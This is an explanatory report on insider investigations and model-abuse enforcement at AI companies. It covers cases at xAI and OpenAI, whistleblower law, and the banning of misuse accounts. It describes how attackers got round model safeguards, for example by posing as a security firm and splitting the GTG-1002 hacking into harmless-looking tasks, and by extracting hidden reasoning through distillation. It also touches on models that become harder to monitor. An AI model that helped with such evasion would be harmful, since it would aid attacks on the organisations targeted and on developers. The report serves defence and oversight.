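Li, an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, helped develop its Grok models. In a complaint filed against him in a California federal court in August 2025, xAI alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own storage on 25 July, after selling about $7 million of xAI stock and accepting a job at OpenAI. According to xAI, he renamed and compressed files and deleted logs to hide the copying, and resigned on 28 July.

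xAI says that it noticed on 11 August, while reviewing logs from its data loss prevention software. The delay was 17 days, far shorter than Google's, but it was long enough for Li to have left. The software had recorded the copying and nobody had looked. A review of each departing employee's recent activity on the day they resign would have found it after three days, and would cost little because resignations are much rarer than alerts. According to the complaint, Li admitted taking files at a meeting with the company on 14 August, and xAI later found material that he had not disclosed.

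xAI went to a civil court, where it could get a ruling quickly. Within days of the complaint, a judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI or another competitor. An order of that kind limits the damage while a case continues, and it did not decide whether the allegations were true.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) sets out the criminal complaint against Alfozan, a Saudi national and US permanent resident who joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. Staff found a recorder in the executive conference room on or about 30 September 2026. It was wrapped in toilet paper in a USB port behind a television, and its contents were encrypted. Alfozan was not authorized to use the room, but cameras had filmed him near it on several dates.

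The access he allegedly used was therefore mostly physical, through a badge that let him into the building. But he also had a work account that gave him access to an internal AI tool. Prosecutors say he asked the tool about meeting rooms and calendars. *הסיפור שמסעיר את ארה"ב*, from the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat, dates these questions from 17 August to 16 September and reports that one was a request for the list of that day's meetings in a particular room. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, adds that he repeatedly asked about OpenAI's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

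OpenAI found the recorder in a security sweep, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*. The conference room had no camera, and OpenAI then installed one. On 5 October it filmed Alfozan entering the room and checking behind the television, according to the Associated Press account in The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). The same day, staff found a similar recorder in a bag he had left unattended in another room. The company says it used its own models to work out what the first device was and where it had come from. OpenAI dismissed him on 9 October, the day he was arrested.

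OpenAI estimated that the recorder had been in place for only two days, but later filings suggest that the recording went on for weeks before the sweep. Prosecutors said on 23 November that the engineer's personal computer held dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). The questions to the internal tool had begun 44 days before the sweep.

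Those questions were a weaker warning sign than they may seem, because many engineers ask where a meeting is. It is more unusual for an employee to ask repeatedly about meetings with one foreign government when his job does not involve them, but a rule that singled out staff by nationality would be unfair and would mostly flag innocent people. A better rule would compare each person's questions with their job. Its alerts could have served as a second signal alongside camera footage of someone near a room he had no work reason to use.

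Alfozan faces one charge, of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He has pleaded not guilty and denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia. His lawyers say he is an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive. In October, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that he had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A week later, they said they had found trade secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one of his devices.

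On 24 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a hearing on that request was set for 3 December. The trial is scheduled for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

### When to stop watching

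OpenAI waited nine days between finding the recorder and the arrest, and the wait produced much stronger evidence. Footage of an employee reaching behind the television is far more incriminating than footage of him near a conference room. A company that has found a hidden microphone can also move its sensitive meetings while it watches, so waiting need not do much harm.

But a suspect may leave the country. *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the FBI, Alfozan, his wife and another family member had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that prosecutors allege Alfozan's wife and infant son left in October. According to Ding's indictment, he booked a one-way flight to Beijing six days after Google's investigator interviewed him.

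The decision to intervene or keep monitoring should depend mainly on what the company could lose by waiting and whether it could recover the loss. If someone is copying model weights, responders should stop the transfer at once, even at the risk of accusing an innocent engineer, because no later step can recover the copy. They should also act at once if a suspect can delete the logs. If the employee has only asked odd questions or opened documents without copying them, a week of closer monitoring may clear up the matter without harming anyone. A resignation or a planned trip abroad shortens the time available.

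As a middle course, engineers can slow all large transfers from a cluster, or replace everyone's access keys in what looks like routine maintenance. This protects the secret without revealing the reason to the suspect, and gives investigators a day or two. It works better if the company has done such maintenance before, so that nobody finds it strange.

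## When the person investigated has raised safety concerns

An insider investigation is much harder to judge when the suspect is a critic of the company. Investigators can question an employee, read their work messages and recommend dismissal. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic can use those powers by reporting a suspected leak, and even an honest investigation may frighten colleagues out of raising concerns. But people who work on safety also see some of the company's most sensitive material. A few may leak it, and someone who has leaked a trade secret can claim afterward that it was whistleblowing.

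If staff stay silent, the company loses warnings it needs. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to OpenAI from twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, the members wrote that months before the Hugging Face break-in, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

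In 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner says he was really dismissed for taking security concerns to the board. That June, more than a dozen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for better whistleblower protection, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

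### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety and alignment at OpenAI. The fullest account of their dismissal is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem. In the summer of 2026 they worried about new designs that would let models reason for longer while writing less down.

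Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says he also gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak with Greenblatt.

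Korbak knew Greenblatt through the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examine the incident, and METR hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. He says he communicated with Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September The Information published an article claiming that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI began a leak investigation. Its global security investigations team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators said they suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read what the researchers had written to him on Signal. The investigators found that some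 of the researchers had set those messages to disappear.

About a week later, around the start of October, OpenAI called the three into separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. Korbak wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026).

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

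OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information and that their safety concerns had nothing to do with the firings. On 9 October its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that the company remains very forgiving of mistakes made in good faith, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI also told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*.

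The researchers say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak says he heard that he was dismissed for the way he communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni says he was dismissed for speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, quoted in Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, the company had given her access for recruiting, and IT never acted on her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later said the company didn't have a problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the information, but it has not said so, and she says she didn't share it.

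Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that in their letter the three also denied being The Information's source and said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and top executives. Greenblatt, too, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, who received it or which rule the researchers broke. Information Age cites a BBC report that the material included an outside organisation's analysis of OpenAI's models. That analysis might be METR's, but the report doesn't settle whether Korbak was allowed to discuss it. OpenAI publicly accuses the three of mishandling information, which is a broader and vaguer charge than leaking to a journalist. It may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, including the researchers' privacy, but those reasons don't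 explain why it couldn't give the details to the researchers, who say they received nothing in writing.

The researchers haven't proved their case either. They have not published Balesni's authorisation or the version of the proposal he sent, and nobody can check the messages that disappeared. It is suspicious that OpenAI dismissed three prominent critics at once, but two of them had also been in contact with the man investigators reportedly suspected. It would help to know what happened to the other employees the investigators interviewed, especially any who used Signal in the same way but hadn't criticised the company. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes Balesni himself as half wishing for a less sinister explanation, that it was just "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

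Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak. Korbak calls them a basic security practice throughout Silicon Valley, and if he is roughly right, treating them as a warning sign would flag many innocent people, as the alerts did in the earlier arithmetic. A company can still reasonably object to staff discussing work on an app that deletes the record, particularly when it may have to preserve evidence for a government investigation. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. Breaking a record-keeping rule would normally call for a warning, unless the employee had already received one or was hiding something worse.

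The House Democrats wrote to OpenAI on 29 October, asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply, and none of the three appears to have sued.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the most relevant law. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its whistleblower rules apply alongside an older California law that covers every industry. Federal protection is piecemeal and depends on what the whistleblower reports. The table sets out the main protections.

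| Law | Who is covered | Which disclosures | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California Labor Code, section 1107.1) | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem |
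| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | All employees, but not contractors | Suspected violations of law, including SB 53 | A government agency, the police, a public inquiry, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Trade secrets disclosed in confidence, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer |
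| US securities whistleblower rules | Any individual | Possible violations of securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors and others with a work connection, and relatives at risk of retaliation | Breaches of EU law in listed fields; the AI Act adds breaches of its own rules, with effect due from August 2026 | The employer's internal channel or a public authority; the public only in limited cases, such as imminent danger |

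In July 2024, whistleblowers told the SEC that OpenAI had illegally imposed restrictive severance and nondisclosure terms, according to the Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove its not silencing staff* (2024).

SB 53, in the text reproduced by FindLaw, defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

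The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition of a covered employee unclear. A broad reading could include anyone in information security, since unauthorised access to model weights can be a critical safety incident, while a narrow one might include only a few members of a safety team. Early drafts also covered contractors, board members and corporate officers, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*. The final law does not protect contractors, who often do safety testing, or outside evaluators.

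A disclosure to an outside safety organisation would almost certainly not qualify under either California law. METR and Redwood Research are private bodies, so they are not permitted recipients, however serious the danger or expert their staff. The EU directive would not treat them as public authorities either. If the company has authorised the contact, the employee can rely on that authorisation, but the dispute is then about what it allowed.

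The three researchers would have a better argument based on what they said inside OpenAI. If Balesni told an executive with authority over him about a qualifying danger, the law would protect that conversation even if it did not protect his contact with Greenblatt. He would still have to show that he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial danger. A general warning that models are becoming harder to monitor may not meet that standard, though SB 53 does cover the risk of a model evading its developer's control.

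An employee who sues must first show that a protected disclosure probably contributed to the dismissal. Under the rules in the FindLaw text, the company must then prove, by the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. OpenAI's unexplained "breach of trust" would not meet that standard. A judge can also temporarily block retaliation, and must consider the chilling effect on other staff when deciding whether to. These provisions are probably a stronger deterrent than the civil penalty, which the Institute for Law & AI puts at no more than $10,000 per violation.

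The main consequence for investigators is that a company can't enforce a confidentiality policy against a protected disclosure. If an employee has reported a qualifying danger to the Attorney General, investigators must not treat the report as a leak. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attacks, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. An OpenAI employee could therefore be protected for giving information to the company's opponent in court.

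Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The quarterly sharing requirement does not apply to an officer or director whom the report accuses. The insider risk team should have no access to anything that could identify who used the channel. The Institute for Law & AI points out that an employee may use the channel in good faith but lack the "reasonable cause" needed for a retaliation claim, so a breach of anonymity could leave that person without protection.

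### A fairer procedure

A company could use a stricter procedure when a suspect has recently raised a safety concern, or when the suspected recipient of leaked material is a regulator, a journalist or a safety organisation. Because a thief might raise a concern just to get this treatment, the procedure should slow down only punishment, and containment should be equally fast for every suspect.

Before anyone reads a message, the lead investigator should write down the suspected breach, the dates, and the systems and people involved. A lawyer should have to approve any extension of this scope. Wang says that in her case, an investigation that began with a leaked story about a model's design eventually reached an executive's inbox. A written scope would show whether there was a good reason to go that far. It would also require investigators to open a separate case when they find unrelated misconduct,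 which takes time and may let a minor offender escape.

The lawyer should come from outside the company and report to the board or one of its committees, because the company's own lawyers may have to defend the managers whom the employee criticised. Outside counsel is expensive and needs several days to learn the background. This lawyer also isn't fully independent, because the company pays the bill. It would help if the company also paid for the employee to get a few hours of advice from a separate lawyer, which would add little to the cost.

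The managers whom the person criticised should not choose the suspects, run the interviews or decide the penalty. But they often know the work best and can explain why an odd-looking download was innocent, so investigators should question them as witnesses. A small developer may struggle to find a senior person who has had no part in the argument, so the decision may have to go to a director who knows little about the technology.

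Investigators' access to personal phones needs firm limits. Section 980 of the California Labor Code generally bars employers from demanding employees' personal messages, but lets them request messages they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An employee asked for messages in a room with security officers may not feel free to refuse. The phone may also contain messages to a doctor, a lawyer or the Attorney General's office.

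Investigators should ask in writing for specific conversations and dates, and give the employee a day to get advice. An outside examiner can then extract only those messages. Refusing should not count as proof of guilt. But a guilty employee can delete everything during that day, so the company will lose some cases it could have won. Before making the request, the company should secure the records it already controls, such as Slack messages and file logs.

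If the company decides to dismiss someone, it should give them the rule, the conduct and the evidence in writing, with secrets removed where necessary. Written reasons can reveal how investigators work, help the employee in court and embarrass the company. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi notes that Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly which action he was fired for. The post says this made the company look worse and suggests it may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 case. But a company that can't write down its reasons will have trouble meeting SB 53's burden of proof later.

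A panel of people who took no part in the investigation should hear any appeal before the dismissal becomes final. Two or three weeks of paid leave would usually allow enough time for this. The company has to keep paying someone it distrusts and wait longer to dismiss them. The panel also has to see the sensitive material, so slightly more people could leak it. The company can remove the employee's access to sensitive systems in the meantime, but whoever does so should record the security reason, because removing access can itself be retaliation.

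Employees also need an approved way to talk to outside researchers. In their letter, the three researchers asked OpenAI for clear rules on this. The rules should name the allowed organisations, topics and messaging apps, and the person who can quickly approve a document for sharing. Anthropic has told staff to share information with METR's embedded evaluators except in certain categories, including model architectures. This rule is easy to follow, but it excludes the subject that Balesni and Korbak thought outsiders needed to discuss.

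OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research, one of four outside organisations that now assess its models from inside the company, is more restrictive. Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with authorised employees, and the parties must keep a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026). According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

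Such a record could have protected Korbak by showing exactly what he told METR. It could also discourage employees from telling an assessor anything a manager would dislike. A company could reduce this problem by keeping the records with outside counsel and letting investigators open them only for a specific, written allegation, but a real leak through the channel would then take longer to find.

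## Finding and stopping customers who abuse a model

An abuse team investigates far more people than an insider risk team does, and it has never met them. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, or about 7,900 a day (Anthropic, 2026). Software has to make or prepare most of those decisions. Investigators concentrate on the few accounts that someone organised, skilled or dangerous seems to be running.

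Anthropic's published process for handling abuse cases has five stages: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt and strengthen. Where relevant, the company then shares its findings with governments, partners and the public. Real cases don't always follow these stages in order. Investigators may ban an account before they know who owns it, and sometimes they never identify the owner.

### Detecting misuse

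Many leads come from classifiers, which can block an answer or queue a conversation for someone to read. They work best on requests that are harmful in themselves, such as asking for help making a pathogen. They are weaker when each request looks innocent and only the pattern is harmful.

Distillation attacks can be hard to detect from any single account. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a programmer who uses Claude heavily could easily reach, so software has to compare accounts with one another to detect the campaign.

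Other leads come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at technology companies under false identities. Anthropic found many of their accounts through public reporting, and then more by exchanging information privately with partners. Web development and general programming made up 87% of their use of Claude, so a classifier would have had little to flag. Outside researchers also report jailbreaks, which abusers may already be using.

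Software can scan customers' conversations, as it can employees' questions to internal tools. An investigator should open a customer's conversation only after a flag, a tip or a legal request, and should record the reason. Investigators also depend on what the company has kept. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered some business customers agreements not to store prompts after the model answers. This protects a hospital's records, for example, but if someone hijacks the hospital's account, investigators may have little more than billing and network data.

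### Investigating an account

An investigator usually starts with one flagged account and looks for others with the same payment card, phone number, network address or device, or with oddly similar prompts. Any one of these links can mislead, because relatives share cards and thousands of strangers can share a network address if they use the same VPN (a service that hides a user's location). So the investigator looks for several links before treating accounts as a group.

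Customers' conversations are unusually rich evidence because people tell a chatbot what they are trying to do. In August 2026, OpenAI investigators looking into AI-generated social media posts found a much larger Russian operation behind them, built around a supposed research institute in Israel, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026).

However, operators may lie to their own bosses. OpenAI's threat report of 8 October 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers another Russian campaign, which ran a fake research centre in Latin America. The operators had ChatGPT write their internal progress reports, which mentioned the centre. They also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they had no part in but could take credit for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.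 OpenAI could not corroborate everything in the reports.

Investigators may also read the words of people who have no connection to the abuse. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* recounts Anthropic's claim that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their own customers' requests to Claude and passed off its answers as their own. One such request contained surveillance footage of a tracked individual. An investigator has good reason to read enough of these requests to understand the forwarding, but much less reason to study the customers.

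### Working out who is responsible

A developer can ban an account for its activity without knowing who is behind it. Knowing who is responsible matters more when the developer wants to warn victims, help the police or accuse someone publicly. The developer should have stronger evidence for an accusation than for a ban.

OpenAI was fairly cautious about attribution in its October report. The operators of the Latin American campaign wrote mainly in Russian, appeared to be in Russia and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on access from there (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI saw signs of a connection to an organisation that reportedly succeeded the influence operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group, but it did not attribute the campaign to a specific group. It also traced a set of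 fake journalists to Iran but did not say who employed them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that an attack's complexity is no longer a useful clue that a government is behind it, because a model can supply much of the skill. Anthropic linked one espionage operation to Russia based on an operator's language, methods and choice of targets, and on consistency with public reporting about the group Midnight Blizzard.

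Account ownership can mislead investigators too. In another case in the report, criminals stole a company's API key, the code that lets its software use an AI model, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a case like this, the developer should cancel the key and warn the customer, who is also a victim.

In September 2026, OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of a distillation campaign. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence. There can be good reasons to withhold evidence, since publishing it may teach the next group what to hide. But Moonshot is OpenAI's competitor, and outsiders can't tell from the accusation alone how strong the case is.

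### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a group that used Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on companies and governments. According to Anthropic's November 2025 report, its staff noticed suspicious activity in mid-September. The operators had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing its clients' defences. They had also split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

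Investigators spent the next ten days working out the extent of the campaign. They banned accounts as they identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The public learned of the campaign about two months after the first signal.

Anthropic said that the group targeted about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. Claude's reports to the attackers sometimes included passwords that didn't work. This hindered the attackers, but it also makes investigations harder, because a break-in recorded in the model's output may not have happened. The supposed victim has to check, which is another reason to contact victims early.

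Anthropic said it had high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. It did not name the victims or publish the evidence for that judgement, so the account relies mostly on Anthropic's own statements.

GTG-1002 might not have stood out from its list of techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), an Anthropic study of 832 banned accounts, reports that the group used 30 techniques, fewer than several accounts that the study rated low-risk. The group was distinctive because it had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out one stage of an attack after another. To detect the next such group, software would have to track how an account links actions together over time.

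### Banning at once or watching longer

Anthropic banned GTG-1002's accounts while it was still investigating. Delaying a ban can produce better evidence, as in an insider case, and may also reveal more accounts and victims. But the developer would be supplying the abuser's main tool during the delay.

Attacks can also be fast. In the September report, Anthropic describes criminals who went from a single stolen developer token (a digital key) to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. If investigators had watched for a day, the attack would have finished before they acted. When someone is using a model to break into a system, responders should cut off access immediately and investigate using saved records.

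Waiting does less harm when hardly anyone reads an influence operation, and a week of observation may reveal the rest of the network. With distillation, the harm depends on volume. According to CyberScoop, the largest campaign Anthropic has measured, which it attributes to operators affiliated with Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. At that rate, it would have matched the February total for all three companies in under a week.

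Engineers can sometimes block harmful answers, or slow an account down, while leaving it open. This limits the damage, but a careful operator may soon notice. Investigators should be able to ban an account without approval when people are in danger. Leaving a known abuser active should require approval from someone senior and a lawyer, and a written deadline, since the company may later have to explain the decision to a victim.

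### How banned customers return

A banned customer can open another account with a new email address, payment card and VPN. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) uses the word "recidivism" for a probably Russian influence operation that came back after a ban. Criminals who use stolen API keys don't need their own account.

Organised groups prepare for bans. A joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), describes companies that spread their requests across developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers that conceal who the customer is. If one route closes, their software switches to another.

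OpenAI now bans thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The number could be high because OpenAI detects abuse well, because new accounts are easy to get, or both. A better measure of enforcement would be how long a banned group takes to return to its earlier volume of use. Identity checks would slow that return, but they would also burden honest customers and give the company more personal data to protect.

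Developers can share account details and network addresses to make it harder for a group banned by one to move to another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to exchange information on distillation, according to Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*. An honest customer whom one company bans by mistake could have trouble with all three, so the companies should share the evidence for a ban along with the customer's name.

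### Using a case to improve the safeguards

In 2025, Anthropic caught a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. It banned the accounts, started building a classifier for that kind of activity, added another detection method to its normal enforcement system and sent technical indicators to partners.

On 30 September, OpenAI disclosed a distillation campaign that targeted "protected reasoning", the chain of thought it hides from users. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the earliest activity to the first week of July. The operators manipulated the model's interactions to get at the reasoning, and did not break OpenAI's encryption or get into a database.

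In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported a test in which automated attackers tried to recover a model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones. OpenAI ran the test itself, and because it changed both the model and the safeguards, the new safeguards may not account for the whole improvement. The test also covered only the theft of hidden reasoning. Rivals can still collect the ordinary answers that OpenAI has to show its customers, though these are less useful for training.

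### What the published cases can show

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Their study is the most systematic public evidence on how hackers misuse a model. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations.

They then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential harm. They added these parts, whereas conventional risk formulas multiply them. Suppose a beginner accidentally gets a model to write a working computer worm. The beginner has no malicious intent, so multiplication would give a score of zero and hide the case. Addition keeps it visible. The score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict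 whether an attack would succeed.

The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The most common use was developing malware (560 accounts). Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, though part of that gap may come from Anthropic's scoring, which gives the most weight to activities like this one.

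The study is good evidence of what hackers ask Claude to do, but weaker evidence that hackers in general became more dangerous. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk. They also chose accounts with enough detail to map, which probably favours long, active cases, and they counted each account as one actor, although a group may use many. The sample of 832 accounts is also tiny compared with the 1.45 million bans in six months, though those bans cover every kind of violation.

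Threat reports are even more selective. Anthropic says the cases in its September report are its most notable and novel, and "aren’t typical misuse". In October, OpenAI wrote up two influence operations and did not disclose how many accounts were involved, according to CNA. OpenAI rated the Russian operation five out of six for impact, the highest rating of any campaign it has disrupted. The operation had apparently prompted public comments from politicians in several countries.

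Both companies can report only the abuse they catch. Fewer reported cases in a year could mean that there was less abuse, that abusers hid it better, or that they moved to an open model that runs on their own computers.

### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic's most capable models have classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers for training. Anthropic disclosed this gap in its Risk Report of 14 August 2026, which The Next Web covered in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

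About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors vetted these users, but often not well enough to stop someone trying to make a known biological or chemical weapon. A software setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged conversations, so nobody received an alert that might have exposed the problem.

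The raw transcripts still existed, so Anthropic used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the other 440 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

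That is probably right, but the review has a weakness. Anthropic says a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of the vendors, where dangerous questions would look normal. About 380 of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming outside Anthropic's own teams, and a few people could have read them all within days.

In February, Anthropic rated the risk from its models in this area as very low, without considering the contractor platforms. It now says that the risk at that time was low, and that the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. In August, it raised its rating for misalignment by the same step, but for different reasons.

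An abuse team can look for gaps in monitoring by choosing a harmless test phrase that should trigger the classifier and sending it through every route to the model, including those for staff and contractors. If no alert arrives, either the classifier or the logging is off for that route.

### When to call the police

US law requires online services that find child sexual abuse material to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and Anthropic made 15,079 such reports in the first half of 2026. In most of them, software had matched a file to a known image, which leaves little doubt about what it is. Threats of violence are much harder to judge, because the same words could come from a novelist, an angry teenager or a killer.

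On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to police, as reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They found a violation but no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI required at the time for a referral.

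OpenAI has not published the conversations. Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, says they described scenarios of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, also cites the Journal and adds that some of these employees wanted to contact the police but the company's leaders decided against it. Edelson sues technology companies, so it has an interest in presenting the decision as deliberate. The police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack.

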